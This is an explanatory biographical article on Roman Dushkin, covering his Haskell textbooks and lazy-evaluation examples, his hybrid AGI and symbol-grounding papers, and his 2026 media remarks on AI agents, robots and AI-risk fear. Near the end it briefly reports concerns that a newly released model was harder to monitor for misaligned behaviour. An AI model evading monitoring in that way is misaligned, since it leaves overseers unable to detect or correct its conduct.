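# Roman Dushkin: Russian AI engineer, MEPhI lecturer and author

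## Teaching at MEPhI, railway software and the Haskell books, from 2001

Roman Viktorovich Dushkin (Роман Викторович Душкин) is a Russian developer of artificial intelligence (AI) systems who heads the company A-Ya Expert (А-Я эксперт) and lectures at MEPhI, an engineering university in Moscow. He has written four Russian-language books on the programming language Haskell. *Dushkin, Roman V.*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical journals, lists four research papers from 2018 to 2021 on quantum technologies, adaptive teaching and the automation of buildings.

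MEPhI is the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute, now officially the National Research Nuclear University MEPhI (НИЯУ МИФИ). Most of what we know about Dushkin's early years there comes from Dushkin himself. *Функциональное программирование на языке Haskell* (*Functional Programming in Haskell*; Dushkin, 2023) includes a short biography of him. The 2023 date is that of the electronic edition. The book first came out at the end of 2006, and the biography still uses the university's old name, so it probably describes him as of 2006. Neither the biography nor his MEPhI staff page, *Dushkin R.V.*, lists a degree or a place of study.

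### The course and the railways

From 2001, by his own account, Dushkin lectured on functional programming to fourth-year students of MEPhI's cybernetics department. Functional programming means building programs from functions that turn inputs into outputs and change nothing else. Dushkin started from the text of the lectures G. M. Sergievsky had given on the subject until 2001, which he says he radically reworked. Sergievsky's course used Lisp, a language from the late 1950s. Dushkin moved it to Haskell, a purely functional language that computes a value only when it is needed, and rewrote all the laboratory exercises. He also added a formal justification of the functional style and its practical uses.

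The change of language was not routine. In the same book, Dushkin complains that Russia's academic school was content to illustrate functional programming with Lisp, and that only enthusiasts were promoting Haskell. Lisp allows the functional style but does not require it, so a programmer can overwrite a stored value whenever that seems easier. Ordinary Haskell code has no command for this, so students who do the exercises in Haskell cannot fall back on old habits. Dushkin thanks his students for helping to make the lectures easier for unprepared beginners, which suggests that the early versions were difficult. He also teaches functional programming at MEPhI today, in a post that the university dates from 2023.

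Alongside his lecturing, Dushkin by his own account worked on automated control systems for rail transport, both as a member of the development team and as its manager. Some of these were real-time systems, which had to respond within a fixed time. They supported control processes in various parts of the Russian railway industry, and he says he built them with functional programming, object-oriented programming (which organises a program around objects that hold their own data) and methods from AI. He names no system, employer or dates, so it is impossible to tell how much of this software was functional code or what the AI in it did. MEPhI's staff page credits him with long experience of intelligent systems for transport, but doesn't name any either.

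### An endless list in two lines

What attracted him to Haskell is easier to see from a piece of it. Dushkin (2023), in *Справочник по языку Haskell* (*Haskell Reference*), his second book, opens the chapter on functions with this definition from the standard library:

```
repeat :: a -> [a]
repeat x = xs
  where
    xs = x:xs
```

The first line gives the type of the function *repeat*, which takes one value of any type *a* and returns a list of values of that type. The rest defines the list. A colon puts one element at the front of a list, so `1:[2,3]` is `[1,2,3]`. The word *where* introduces a name, here `xs`, that exists only inside the function. So `repeat x` returns `xs`, which is `x` followed by `xs` itself.

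This definition is circular. Replacing `xs` on the right-hand side with what it stands for turns `x:xs` into `x:(x:xs)`, then `x:(x:(x:xs))`, and so on. An ordinary list ends with an empty list, `[]`, but this definition never supplies one. Dushkin explains that the result is infinite because the recursion (the definition's use of itself) never stops.

In most programming languages a definition like this would hang the program, because those languages compute an argument before they use it. To put `x` in front of `xs`, the machine would first have to compute the whole of `xs`, which would again require the whole of `xs`. Haskell is "lazy", meaning that it stores `xs` as an instruction and carries it out only as far as another function requires.

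Suppose, then, that a program asks for the first three elements of `repeat 7`. The library function for this is *take*. Leaving aside lists that run out early, two lines describe it:

```
take 0 _ = []
take n (y:ys) = y : take (n-1) ys
```

Haskell tries these lines from the top. With a count of 3 the first line does not fit. The second needs to know only that the list has a first element and a remainder, and a single step of work on `xs` is enough to establish that. The calculation runs as follows:

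```
take 3 xs
= take 3 (7:xs)
= 7 : take 2 xs
= 7 : 7 : take 1 xs
= 7 : 7 : 7 : take 0 xs
= 7 : 7 : 7 : []
```

At the last step the count is 0, so the first line applies. The underscore in that line marks an argument the function does not use, and Dushkin explains later in the chapter that Haskell does not compute such values. The program returns `[7,7,7]` and stops without computing a fourth element.

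Some programs never finish, even with lazy evaluation. The first book defines *length* as 0 for an empty list and otherwise 1 plus the length of the remainder. Computing the length of `repeat 7` never finishes because the list is infinite, so the recursion never reaches an empty list.

Postponing work like this is safe because the functions change nothing outside themselves. If computing `xs` also altered a stored number, the program's result would depend on when `xs` was computed. But a program that can change nothing cannot print its answer either, and Dushkin admits that a general-purpose language needs input and output. He describes Haskell's solution as a separate sublanguage. Operations such as reading a character from the keyboard have a special type, IO, and the programmer combines them in a fixed order. Haskell stays pure outside that sublanguage. This is an application of the monad,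 a container type with rules for chaining one computation to the next. Monads have a reputation for baffling beginners, and Dushkin's first book has a whole chapter on them.

### The first book, 2006

Dushkin says he wrote *Functional Programming in Haskell* because no full textbook or reference work on the language existed in Russian. He thought the English ones gave meagre, formal descriptions of the syntax and taught the material in no sensible order. As an example, he cites Simon Thompson's *Haskell: The Craft of Functional Programming*, a standard textbook, which he says jumps from lists to the general principles of software development, and from the class system to input and output with hardly a word on monads.

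This seems a little harsh. Thompson's book is described on HaskellWiki, the Haskell community's own site, as a book about the process of writing programs, for people with little or no experience of functional programming. A running case study introduces the harder features early, so some of the jumping about is deliberate. Dushkin preferred the order of a mathematics course and used it in his own book, which has seven chapters of five sections each, with exercises and answers, and is about 600 pages long.

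Chapter 1 covers the history of functional programming, the properties of functional languages, and how to construct functions and prove things about them. The next three chapters teach Haskell systematically, from lists and types through classes (with a comparison to C++ and Java) to monads. Dushkin says that a reader who only wants to learn Haskell can stop there. Chapter 5 covers the mathematics that functional programming grew out of, combinatory logic and the lambda calculus, two systems from the first half of the twentieth century that express all computation through functions. Chapter 6 is about translators, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, and its examples include a Haskell interpreter written in Haskell.

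He wrote for students and postgraduates in applied mathematics and AI, and for working programmers who wanted a reference. He expected them to know discrete mathematics and the theory of algorithms. He warned that the chapters on Haskell were deliberately dry. They set out the syntax but say little about how to use it, which he said would allow, and even force, readers to find their own way. The warning is odd because one page earlier he had complained that English manuals were meagre and formal.

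The seventh and last chapter, nearly 70 pages long, is about AI and is the best early evidence of where his interests lay. He defines AI as a set of methods for loosely specified problems, which have either no algorithm or one that is too complicated. After a short history, he discusses three of them.

The first subject is fuzzy mathematics. Fuzzy logic treats a temperature as warm to some degree between 0 and 1, where ordinary logic allows only warm or not warm. A "membership function" gives the degree for each temperature. It might rise in a straight line from 0 at 15 degrees to 1 at 22, then fall back to 0 at 30, which would make 18.5 degrees half warm. Dushkin concentrates on piecewise-linear functions like this one, made of straight segments, and shows how to compare them, do arithmetic on them and combine them logically. He includes a Haskell module for the purpose. Haskell suits the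 subject because a fuzzy value is itself a function, and the language lets a programmer pass functions around and combine them as freely as numbers.

Dushkin next covers logical inference, in which the programmer writes knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that" and a program called an inference engine draws conclusions from them. The engine can work forwards from known facts to their consequences, or backwards from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it. Dushkin also covers fuzzy versions of both, in which facts and conclusions are true to a degree. He regards the interpreters of functional languages as natural inference engines.

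The section on natural language covers programs that converse with their users. Dushkin restricts the problem to a limited, businesslike form of language, and the program translates each phrase into an internal notation for its meaning. This was a conventional approach in 2006. In all these methods, a person writes the rules and symbols by hand, and none of the chapter's headings mentions neural networks or learning from data. Dushkin was already interested in AI before he wrote the chapter. The biography in the same book refers to earlier papers on fuzzy mathematics and AI, and to conferences of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence.

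### A harsh verdict, and three more books

*Haskell Reference* carries a 2007 copyright, and its introduction refers to 2007 as the present. DMK Press printed a 540-page edition in 2016, and the electronic edition is based on it. Dushkin writes in the introduction that the only Russian book on functional programming in Haskell had come out at the end of 2006. He says it covered almost the whole language, but incompletely and somewhat superficially, and that its fairly serious mathematics put off unprepared readers. He calls it a "first pancake", after the Russian proverb that the first pancake always comes out lumpy.

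Dushkin does not say who wrote this lumpy pancake, but he is almost certainly criticizing his own book, not a rival's. The date, subject and heavy mathematics all fit his first book, and a year earlier he had said that there was no proper Haskell textbook in Russian. All four Russian titles in HaskellWiki's list of Haskell books are his, with *Functional Programming in Haskell* listed first.

Judging by page counts, he was right about the gaps. The first book listed the functions of Prelude, the standard module that Haskell loads by default, in an appendix of fewer than 60 pages, and had no comparable listing of the other libraries. The reference book has about 100 pages on syntax and common techniques, followed by over 400 on the standard libraries, from Prelude to the modules for text. The publisher presents it as the first book in Russian to describe these libraries. Dushkin wrote it for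 people who already know the language and want a quick answer without searching the internet. He takes most of his examples from Prelude so that the reader learns the syntax from code that every Haskell programmer uses.

The book sticks to Haskell 98, the 1998 standard for the language, so parts of it are out of date. One section explains a notation that lets a programmer define the factorial much as a mathematician would, by giving the value for *n* + 1 in terms of the value for *n*. Dushkin reports that the Haskell community had split over this notation and that some leading programmers had signed a memorandum against it. He leaves programmers to decide for themselves whether to use it. The 2010 standard dropped it.

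The third book, *Практика работы на языке Haskell* (*Practical Work in Haskell*, 2010), is about tools. HaskellWiki lists it as 288 pages long and published by DMK Press. It covers translators, development environments, utilities, specialised libraries, and manuals and archives, briefly describing each tool and its functions, with examples of its use. Dushkin aimed the book at both beginners and professionals, and it came with a CD containing all the tools. His first book had only an appendix of about 25 pages on tools, mostly lists of compiler options. In 2007 he had called for more material on different aspects of Haskell and for different audiences, and the 2010 book added material of the first kind.

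*14 занимательных эссе о языке Haskell и функциональном программировании* is the last of the four on HaskellWiki's list. The Australian bookseller Readings, which sells it as *14 entertaining essays on language Haskell and functional programming*, says it collects articles that Dushkin published in, or prepared for, *Potential*, a popular science journal for students and teachers. He arranged them to lead from first steps to more advanced topics, with many practical problems solved in Haskell. The paperback has 144 pages, less than a quarter of the length of the first book. It is meant for students at technical universities, computer science teachers and anyone else with a keen interest, an audience much closer to the unprepared readers whom the mathematics had put off in 2006. Readings dates its copy to January 2018, but that is a print-to-order reissue, not the first edition.

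It is harder to establish how good the books are, because the judgements of them come from Dushkin and from people selling them. HaskellWiki describes most of the English-language textbooks on its list but gives only the titles of Dushkin's four. Its separate page on the 2010 book is promotional in tone and calls it a good aid for beginners and professionals. The most critical assessment of any of the books is still Dushkin's own, from 2007.

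## AI companies and research on general AI, from 2019

### The agency and A-Ya Expert

By 2019 Dushkin was working with the Artificial Intelligence Agency (Агентство Искусственного Интеллекта), a Moscow firm that published a 16-page comparison of national AI strategies by him and three co-authors that year. He gave his affiliation as "Artificial Intelligence Agency, Deecrypto LLC" in *On J. Searle’s “Chinese Room” from the Hybrid Model* (2020), which the *Siberian Journal of Philosophy* received in January 2020. Deecrypto was probably the agency's legal name.

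*Структура ассоциативно-гетерархической памяти* (*Structure of Associative Heterarchical Memory*; Dushkin, Lelekova and colleagues, 2022) lists Dushkin as the agency's science and technology director. His three co-authors also worked there, Vladimir Stepankov as technical director, Sandra Fadeeva as chief analyst and Vasilisa Lelekova as an analyst. So the agency did research and wrote analytical reports, but neither article mentions any products or clients.

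He now heads a different company. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva introduced him as general director of A-Ya Expert and a developer of AI systems in an on-air interview in September, reported in *Эксперт связал страх перед ИИ с «магическим мышлением»* (2026). The station did not call him the founder or explain what the company sells and to whom. His MEPhI staff page lists his expert work on federal projects that create technology for government agencies, but does not connect those projects with either company.

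### Buildings and vehicles

Dushkin, who had started out in railway software, was writing around 2020 about intelligent buildings, in which software controls and coordinates systems such as heating, lighting and alarms. Math-Net.Ru lists two of his papers on the subject. In 2020, he and M. G. Andronov offered a mathematical justification for what they call the "functional conversion" of technical systems, using intelligent buildings as the example. In 2021, he and A. I. Mohov proposed a model of distributed computing for building automation software. Distributed computing divides the work among several machines, so that a building need not depend on one central computer. Judging by their titles, neither paper reports a trial in a working building.

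Mohov, Andronov, Dushkin and a fourth author had already published a method in 2019 for grading how intelligent a technical system is. Dushkin later returned to transport. His page in MEPhI's repository, *Душкин, Роман Викторович*, lists a 2024 paper with V. V. Klimov and A. Tkachenko on V2X, the exchange of data between a vehicle and everything around it.

His 2019 paper on using software agents to adapt teaching had more influence on later work. The 2022 paper on memory cites it as the source of the team's approach to building agents.

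### From sensors to speech

From 2020 Dushkin's most ambitious papers were about general AI (AGI), a system able to handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can. In *Towards AGI* (2021), Dushkin proposed a cognitive architecture for such a system, which is a plan of its parts, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and of how they connect. The paper appeared at the Computing Conference, held online in July 2021. *Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence Agents* (Dushkin and Stepankov, 2021), a five-page version with almost the same abstract, came out the same year.

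Dushkin calls the architecture "bionic" because it borrows from living things. *Towards AGI* cites the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin alongside Jeff Hawkins and Ray Kurzweil, who both wrote popular books on using knowledge of the brain to engineer a mind. "Hybrid" means the architecture combines systems that learn from data, such as neural networks, with explicit symbols and rules.

*Semantic Supervised Training for General Artificial Cognitive Agents*, another 2021 paper by Dushkin and Stepankov, explains the case for joining two traditions in AI that have opposite faults. Bottom-up systems learn from data. They already recognise some kinds of pattern better than people do, but it is hard to find out why they gave a particular answer. Top-down systems, like the rule-based programs in Dushkin's first Haskell book, work with knowledge written as symbols. They can explain their decisions but have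 trouble learning. Dushkin and Stepankov trace the split to John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and present Minsky as the champion of the bottom-up side. This is doubtful, since Minsky co-wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), the most famous critique of early neural networks.

Dushkin and Stepankov also think that neither tradition has produced understanding. A bee recognises the flowers that hold nectar, they say, but does not understand what it is doing or why. Their example of real learning is a small child who finds a slimy brown lump on a sorrel stem. His grandmother tells him it is a slug. He finds a few more, checks that they are slugs too, and can now recognise one. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a teacher labels examples, would end there. But the child also asks what sort of thing a slug is (a snail, he is told) and whether it bites. Each answer connects the new concept to others he already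 has, and they want a machine to acquire these connections.

With a robot in the child's place, their design works roughly as follows. The robot's camera and microphone take in signals, and filters clean them up. A "Center of Integration", which can be a neural network, merges what the robot sees and hears into one description of the scene. The description passes to the memory, a map of concepts connected to a store of general knowledge and a store of the robot's own experience. There it "excites" related concepts, such as *snail* and *sorrel*.

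The excited concepts go to a "Decision-Making Center", which lists possible reactions and picks the best one. Dushkin and Stepankov suggest using a symbolic inference engine here, but leave open whether some simulation of emotion might make the choice. A "Linguistic Processor", also a neural network, then turns the decision into words, and a loudspeaker or a motor carries it out. The design therefore uses neural networks for perception and speech and symbolic methods for memory and decisions.

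The robot also has to notice what it doesn't know, because its questions to the teacher drive its learning. Dushkin and Stepankov assign this job to the Decision-Making Center but give no method for it. This may be the hardest part to build, because any network of concepts lacks countless possible links, and the robot would have to work out which ones are worth asking about, such as whether something bites. As a shortcut to general knowledge, they propose connecting the robot to an existing store such as Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts.

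They call the article theoretical and present the architecture as a draft for experts to discuss and test. The article cites the same works on semantic maps, inference machines and language processing as *Towards AGI*, so the two papers probably describe much the same machine.

### Symbols that mean something to the machine

Suppose someone built the robot and it talked sensibly about slugs. Would it understand what it was saying? The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer cannot understand anything just by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules and passes back good answers. He seems fluent to the people outside, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle thought a computer is in the same position.

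Dushkin answered this in a 2020 article that defined understanding in terms of neurophysiology, information theory and cybernetics, and sketched an agent that could understand in that sense. His 2021 paper with Stepankov draws on that article and makes the idea more concrete. In it, an agent understands a situation when attending to it activates all the relevant knowledge through associative links. The man in the room can look up which sign follows which in the rulebook, but he has no associative links through which a sign could remind him of anything.

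Searle had already answered this sort of argument. If the room were inside a robot with a camera, he said, the man would just receive more signs he couldn't read, some of them from the camera. Dushkin's definition avoids this reply only if we accept that the right pattern of connections *is* understanding, which Searle denied. So the disagreement is about the definition, and no choice of architecture could settle it. Around the same time, Dushkin wrote two papers on the related problem of how to recognise a "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

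The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols a machine handles can have meaning for the machine itself. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named it in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words and the learner never reaches their meaning. Dushkin and Stepankov presented their solution in *Principles of Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* at a conference in Amsterdam in September 2022. The proceedings are dated 2023.

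Their argument rests on three principles. The first is multisensory integration, in which the machine ties a symbol to input from several senses, so that *slug* is linked to a shape and a texture as well as to other words. The second is a network of concepts, which relates the symbols to one another and supplies context. The third is the hybrid design, which links sensing to symbols. They argue that an agent built this way could understand the meaning and context of the situations it meets.

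Much of this is in Harnad's work. He also proposed a hybrid in which elementary symbols get their meaning from the senses, and suggested using neural networks to learn the connection. Dushkin and Stepankov mainly add the network of concepts. Their paper is again theoretical, so it does not show that an agent with grounded symbols does anything better than one without them.

### Storing a fact and finding it again

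The 2022 paper on memory sets out this network of concepts in mathematical form. Dushkin and Stepankov developed the memory, and Lelekova wrote the text. In the 2021 design the memory was "hierarchical". It is now "heterarchical", meaning that one item can belong to several groupings at once and no single item has to sit at the top. The whole memory has five parts:

```
AG = <S, C, P, H, L>
```

*S* is a set of symbols. *C*, *P* and *H* are networks that hold general knowledge, particular knowledge and the agent's personal history. *L* is a set of associative links between the items in the other four.

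Each symbol in *S* consists of an identifier, which is an arbitrary string, and a set of sensory records sorted by sense. The symbol for a bowl would connect to real bowls through these records, such as the shapes the camera picked out and the sound of the word.

To store facts, Dushkin and colleagues use templates. Each verb has a template with roles to fill, and they offer nine: subject, object, location, time, cause, purpose, tool, material and manner. Their example, the verb "create", uses seven of the nine. A fact is a template with some or all of its roles filled. Suppose the agent learns that a child saw a potter make a bowl out of clay:

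```
fact 1: CREATE  subject = potter, object = bowl, material = clay
fact 2: SEE     subject = child,  object = fact 1
```

The child saw an event, so the object of the second fact is the whole first fact. Dushkin and colleagues consider this the most interesting feature of the memory, because it lets an agent nest facts as freely as people nest clauses. It also makes the memory a "hypergraph", since fact 1 joins three points, while a line in an ordinary graph joins two.

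If someone asks what the potter used for the bowl, the agent has to search its memory for fact 1, which holds the answer in its material role. Every element of the memory has a level of excitation and a function that governs its activation, and every link has a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an element passes on its excitation multiplied by the weight of the link. The question would excite *bowl* to 1. A link of weight 0.8 would then excite fact 1 to 0.8, and a link of weight 0.3 would excite a fact about washing up to 0.3, so the agent would look at fact 1 first.

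That multiplication rule is only an illustration. Dushkin and colleagues leave the actual procedures for processing and inference to later articles, so the 2022 paper gives a precise format for storing knowledge but doesn't show how quickly or reliably an agent would find anything in it.

Dushkin and colleagues write that the format's roles completely cover the situations an agent can find itself in, but there is no role for a recipient. In "the child gave his grandmother a slug", the grandmother is not the object, and she doesn't seem to be a location either. A developer could add a tenth role, since Dushkin and colleagues expect each agent to have its own list.

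The other problem concerns grounding. Some properties in the memory are plain strings of text whose meaning the agent has to discover through its senses. But the programmer writes the meaning of other properties, called "meta-properties", directly into the code, and can do the same for the types of link. Symbols defined this way still mean something only to the programmer.

### After the large models

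The journal accepted the memory paper on 12 September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later.

In the abstract of *Towards AGI*, Dushkin called it an "indisputable fact" that research on narrow AI was starting to slow down because it could not solve general problems. He and Stepankov wrote that the successes of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, "amaze the imagination", but they still thought that understanding needed new architectures. Since then, much larger models of the same family have learned to converse on almost any subject, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, without anyone writing out their concepts or giving them templates for verbs. Dushkin defines understanding as the activation of relevant knowledge, and by that definition it is hard to see why such a model could not understand a question.

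The senses were also central to his design. He and Stepankov had "serious concerns" about whether an agent with only one sense could learn in the way they proposed, but they accepted that chatbots might, and left the question to later research. Early language models learned from text alone and still became quite capable. Many current models also take in images and sound, so the multisensory part of the proposal has held up better than the symbolic part.

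Dushkin's idea of an agent has changed along with the field. The glossary of the 2022 paper defines an AI agent as a complete cybernetic machine that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings through motors or similar devices. In *Профессор Душкин*, an RT news item from June 2026, he describes something closer to a clever assistant, which plans a sequence of actions for a given task, carries them out, studies the feedback and corrects its plan. Such agents are usually hybrids of a sort, because the language model can call on databases, search engines and calculators. But the model makes the decisions and uses the symbolic programs as tools, whereas in Dushkin's architecture the symbolic engine made the decisions, with neural networks in a supporting role.

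His most recent research paper, published in 2026 with Klimov and three others as co-authors, compares "lightweight" language-model agents with GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, in academic work. He presented the comparison in September 2025 at a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. The paper's title refers to a cost-efficient distributed design, in which several small models share the work that a "monolith" would do alone. It is the only one of his papers on AI agents whose title mentions a test; the earlier ones offer designs. MEPhI lists it without an abstract or results, so it is unclear how much the small agents saved and how much quality they lost.

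According to the University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), the best models summarise scientific papers well but cost too much for large-scale literature reviews. The project's solution is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Dividing the work among small agents is another option, but it saves money only if the extra calls between agents cost less than the amount saved. GPT-4o was also a dated comparison by then, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before the conference.

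Dushkin's complaint about black boxes has held up better than his forecast. An inference engine can list the rules that led to its answer, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Other researchers also still propose hybrids. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) proposes a neural and symbolic architecture to implement the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Its decision-maker, which may be neural, symbolic or both, uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. Dushkin's 2021 architecture left less room for choice and favoured symbols.

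## Writing about AI for general readers, and his current roles

Dushkin wrote his papers on general AI for specialists, but he had been writing for a wider public since his Haskell years. His collection of Haskell essays grew out of articles for the popular science journal *Potential*. MEPhI also credits him with popular science and educational publications on AI and digital technologies, without giving their titles. It says he is known for his "active position" on the development of AI in Russia, but doesn't explain what that position is.

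Dushkin shared some of his views in comments to the Russian media in 2026. Each comment is a few sentences long, so it includes his conclusions but only part of his reasoning.

### Professor and senior lecturer

When RT, Vesti and Govorit Moskva quoted Dushkin in 2026, they introduced him as a professor at the Международный научно-исследовательский институт проблем управления (roughly, the International Research Institute for Control Problems). This institute is easy to confuse with the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, whose Russian name is Институт проблем управления.

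They don't describe the institute he does belong to, and its name is ambiguous because *управление* can mean either the control of machines or the management of organisations. The imprint of V. V. Ovchinnikov's *Дорога в мир искусственного интеллекта* (*The Road to the World of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017) contains a small clue. The Moscow-based Institute for Economic Strategies published the book under a programme it ran jointly with "МНИИПУ" to study digital transformation. Those letters fit the full name of Dushkin's institute, so it was probably the partner.

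In Russia, "professor" can be a job or an academic title that the state awards. The outlets link the word to the institute, which suggests a job there, but they don't mention when he got it or what it involves. At MEPhI he is a senior lecturer, a rank below associate professor and professor. Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different employers, but someone who saw only RT's headline, which calls him "Professor Dushkin", would think he held a higher rank than his university gives him.

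MEPhI lists him in its cybernetics department and in a centre for "top-level" educational programmes in AI. He teaches functional programming, game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) and numerical methods, which find approximate answers to problems that are hard to solve exactly. His other two courses are practical research training and a term project on the design of cybernetic systems. None of the five has AI in its title, but in July 2025 he took a 92-hour course at ITMO University on leading a top-level AI programme, so he may be helping to run one.

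Dushkin says he lectured at MEPhI from 2001, but the university says he has worked there since 2023 and doesn't explain the difference. It also lists ten years of work experience, which is far too short for his whole career, since he was already describing his lectures and railway software by 2006. One guess that would reconcile the two accounts is that the ten years count only teaching. About seven of them would then have come before 2023, which would fit an earlier period at MEPhI, and 2023 would be the start of his current employment there.

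He holds these posts alongside his job as general director of A-Ya Expert.

### What people ask AI agents to do

In June Dushkin told the news site Gazeta.Ru that an AI agent is more independent than a chatbot, and RT reported his comments on 10 June. If someone wanted a cheap train ticket to Kazan, a simple chatbot would explain how to look for one. An agent would search the timetable, find that the cheapest train was full, try the next day and perhaps buy the ticket.

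He also said that 55% of requests to such systems in 2025 concerned personal tasks and 30% concerned work. RT gave no source for these figures, but Euronews (2025) had covered a study with the same ones the previous December. A Harvard researcher and Perplexity AI had analysed hundreds of millions of queries to Comet, Perplexity's web browser and assistant. They classed 55% of the queries to its agent as personal, 30% as professional and 16% as educational. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Since both figures match and concern the same year and kind of system, Dushkin's numbers almost certainly came from this study, directly or through the press.

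The study is narrower than RT's summary of it. "Such systems" were one company's product, Comet, which was available for less than half of 2025. According to Euronews, most people who took up the agent were highly educated, lived in rich countries, and worked in technology or other knowledge-heavy fields, so their habits may not be a good guide to how people in Russia use agents. The percentages are shares of queries, not people, so one person who sends 20 requests counts as much as 20 people who send one each.

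"Personal" is ambiguous here too. According to RT's headline, users are turning to AI more often on "personal questions", which could mean practical tasks as well as confiding in a machine. In the study, 57% of queries were about productivity and workflow or learning and research, but only 46% were for work or education. So at least a tenth of all queries must have been productivity or research tasks that people were doing for themselves, such as sorting their own email. Shopping was another of the larger uses.

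RT also opened its report by saying that people "increasingly" bring personal matters to agents, but a single year's percentages can't show an increase. The study did find that users' habits changed over time, but towards more intellectual topics. It is unclear whether "increasingly" was Dushkin's word or RT's.

### Robots on Venus

In a comment about work to the state news service Vesti, published on 27 August, Dushkin said that technical progress had sped up a great deal. He said large changes could come within a few years, beginning with the automation of complex processes, partly by robots. He nevertheless thinks that a robot "will not replace a human". He said robots, especially humanoid ones, will be used first in places where people cannot survive or can work only with great difficulty, and mentioned the idea of sending them to Mars and perhaps Venus.

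Robots on Venus would certainly take no one's job, because people can't work on a surface hot enough to melt lead. Robots have an obvious advantage wherever radiation, pressure or a lack of air would kill a person. If they mostly do work of this kind, they will add to what people can do without displacing many workers.

Dushkin's claim covers only where robots will go first. A machine that can repair equipment on Mars without help could probably do the same in Moscow. Its use there would depend on whether it was cheaper than a mechanic, and Dushkin doesn't discuss cost in the remarks Vesti quotes.

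His choice of humanoid robots is also odd. The usual argument for a humanoid shape is that the robot can use stairs, door handles and tools made for people. This helps in factories, warehouses and homes, but Venus has no stairs or door handles, so a robot built for it could have whatever shape worked best there.

Dushkin's comment about robots leaves out the jobs that software could take over. The agents he had described in June work on a computer, so they wouldn't need a body to do office tasks. In September, Govorit Moskva reported that the head of Humppila, a Finnish municipality, had replaced employees with AI, though one small municipality doesn't show what will happen to employment in general.

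He was more interested in competition between countries. He told Vesti that the societies that master these "new means of production" will race ahead in science, then in innovation, and then in everything else. On this view, countries that adopt the machines too slowly should worry.

### "Magical thinking"

His most contentious remarks came a month later, when many of the people building AI were saying publicly that they were afraid of it.

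By 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In automated development, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, progress could become too fast for people to test one model properly before a stronger one arrives.

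On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention to the danger surged after his post and rose further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Perrigo (2026), in the *TIME* article *The AI Tipping Point*, describes growing alarm inside the industry and the difficulty of turning warnings into action.

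The Financial Times then reported that this alarm had led to cases of anxiety and burnout among people who study the dangers of AI, including several employees of the UK AI Security Institute who had taken leave for mental health reasons. The institute is a government body that tests AI companies' most advanced models. Lee Won-ji (이원지, 2026) summarised the report in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (*Are We Making a Monster?*) for the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. The Financial Times published its report on 22 September, and Dushkin was on the air at Govorit Moskva by the next day.

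Dushkin began with a harm he takes seriously. People who label training data for AI systems may have to look at illegal images and mark them as such, and he said this affects their minds.

He was much less sympathetic to dread of the technology itself. He said the subject was being presented as if somebody had made a special lens to focus all this on us, and that the media can whip up fear in the public. He also said the state will do whatever is necessary, with the help of technology, to protect national security when it is at stake. He accepted that workers have some personal responsibility, but he called it a kind of magical thinking when a worker's head is full of "horror and nightmare". He said this leads to unnecessary thoughts, and that even an engineering education does not protect against it.

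Some of this is reasonable. The labeller is looking at an upsetting photograph, whereas the catastrophe a safety researcher dreads has not happened and may never. Fear also spreads quickly through the news, as Coxon's post shows. And a person's distress is poor evidence about AI, because someone can be ill with worry over a danger that doesn't exist.

But "magical thinking" is a strong term. In psychology it usually means believing that thoughts, words or rituals can cause events they have no causal connection to, such as feeling that imagining an accident will make it happen. Perhaps some frightened engineers do think like this. The worry behind the July letter is different because it describes a chain of causes: AI speeds up AI research, the models improve faster, and the people who test them fall behind. Any of these steps could be wrong, but Dushkin's published remarks don't dispute them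 or discuss any particular danger from AI. His explanation of why people are afraid doesn't show whether their fear is justified.

The insiders' case also has a weakness, because secrecy makes their claims hard for anyone else to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) drew on months of conversations with dozens of people inside the AI companies. These insiders were worried because the technology kept improving faster than they had thought possible, though they did not claim that AI was an imminent threat of the highest order. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admitted that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

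Outsiders can check a few things, however. Hiscott and Hendrycks also discuss concerns that OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. Researchers can test this because it is a specific claim about a specific model.

The deeper disagreement is about governments. Dushkin expects the state to do what is necessary for security. The signatories also want a government to act, but they evidently wrote the letter because they didn't think it would do so unprompted. Dushkin's own comments from August suggest a reason for doubt. If the societies that master AI first will race ahead of the others, every government has a motive to hurry, and a country that slows down alone gives up its lead. This is the usual argument for an international effort, which the letter asked for. Dushkin's confidence makes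 most sense if the main danger is a hostile country with better technology. If the danger comes from the technology itself, a state that builds it faster to protect its citizens may be adding to the risk.

Dushkin said that companies must give employees who are frightened of AI psychological support, and should also carry out psychological check-ups. Support is worth having even if the fear is well founded, since a researcher on sick leave needs help either way. The check-ups are more awkward, because a company that examines its staff for fear of its own product has an interest in treating that fear as a symptom, and an engineer who has found a real fault might keep quiet about it to pass.
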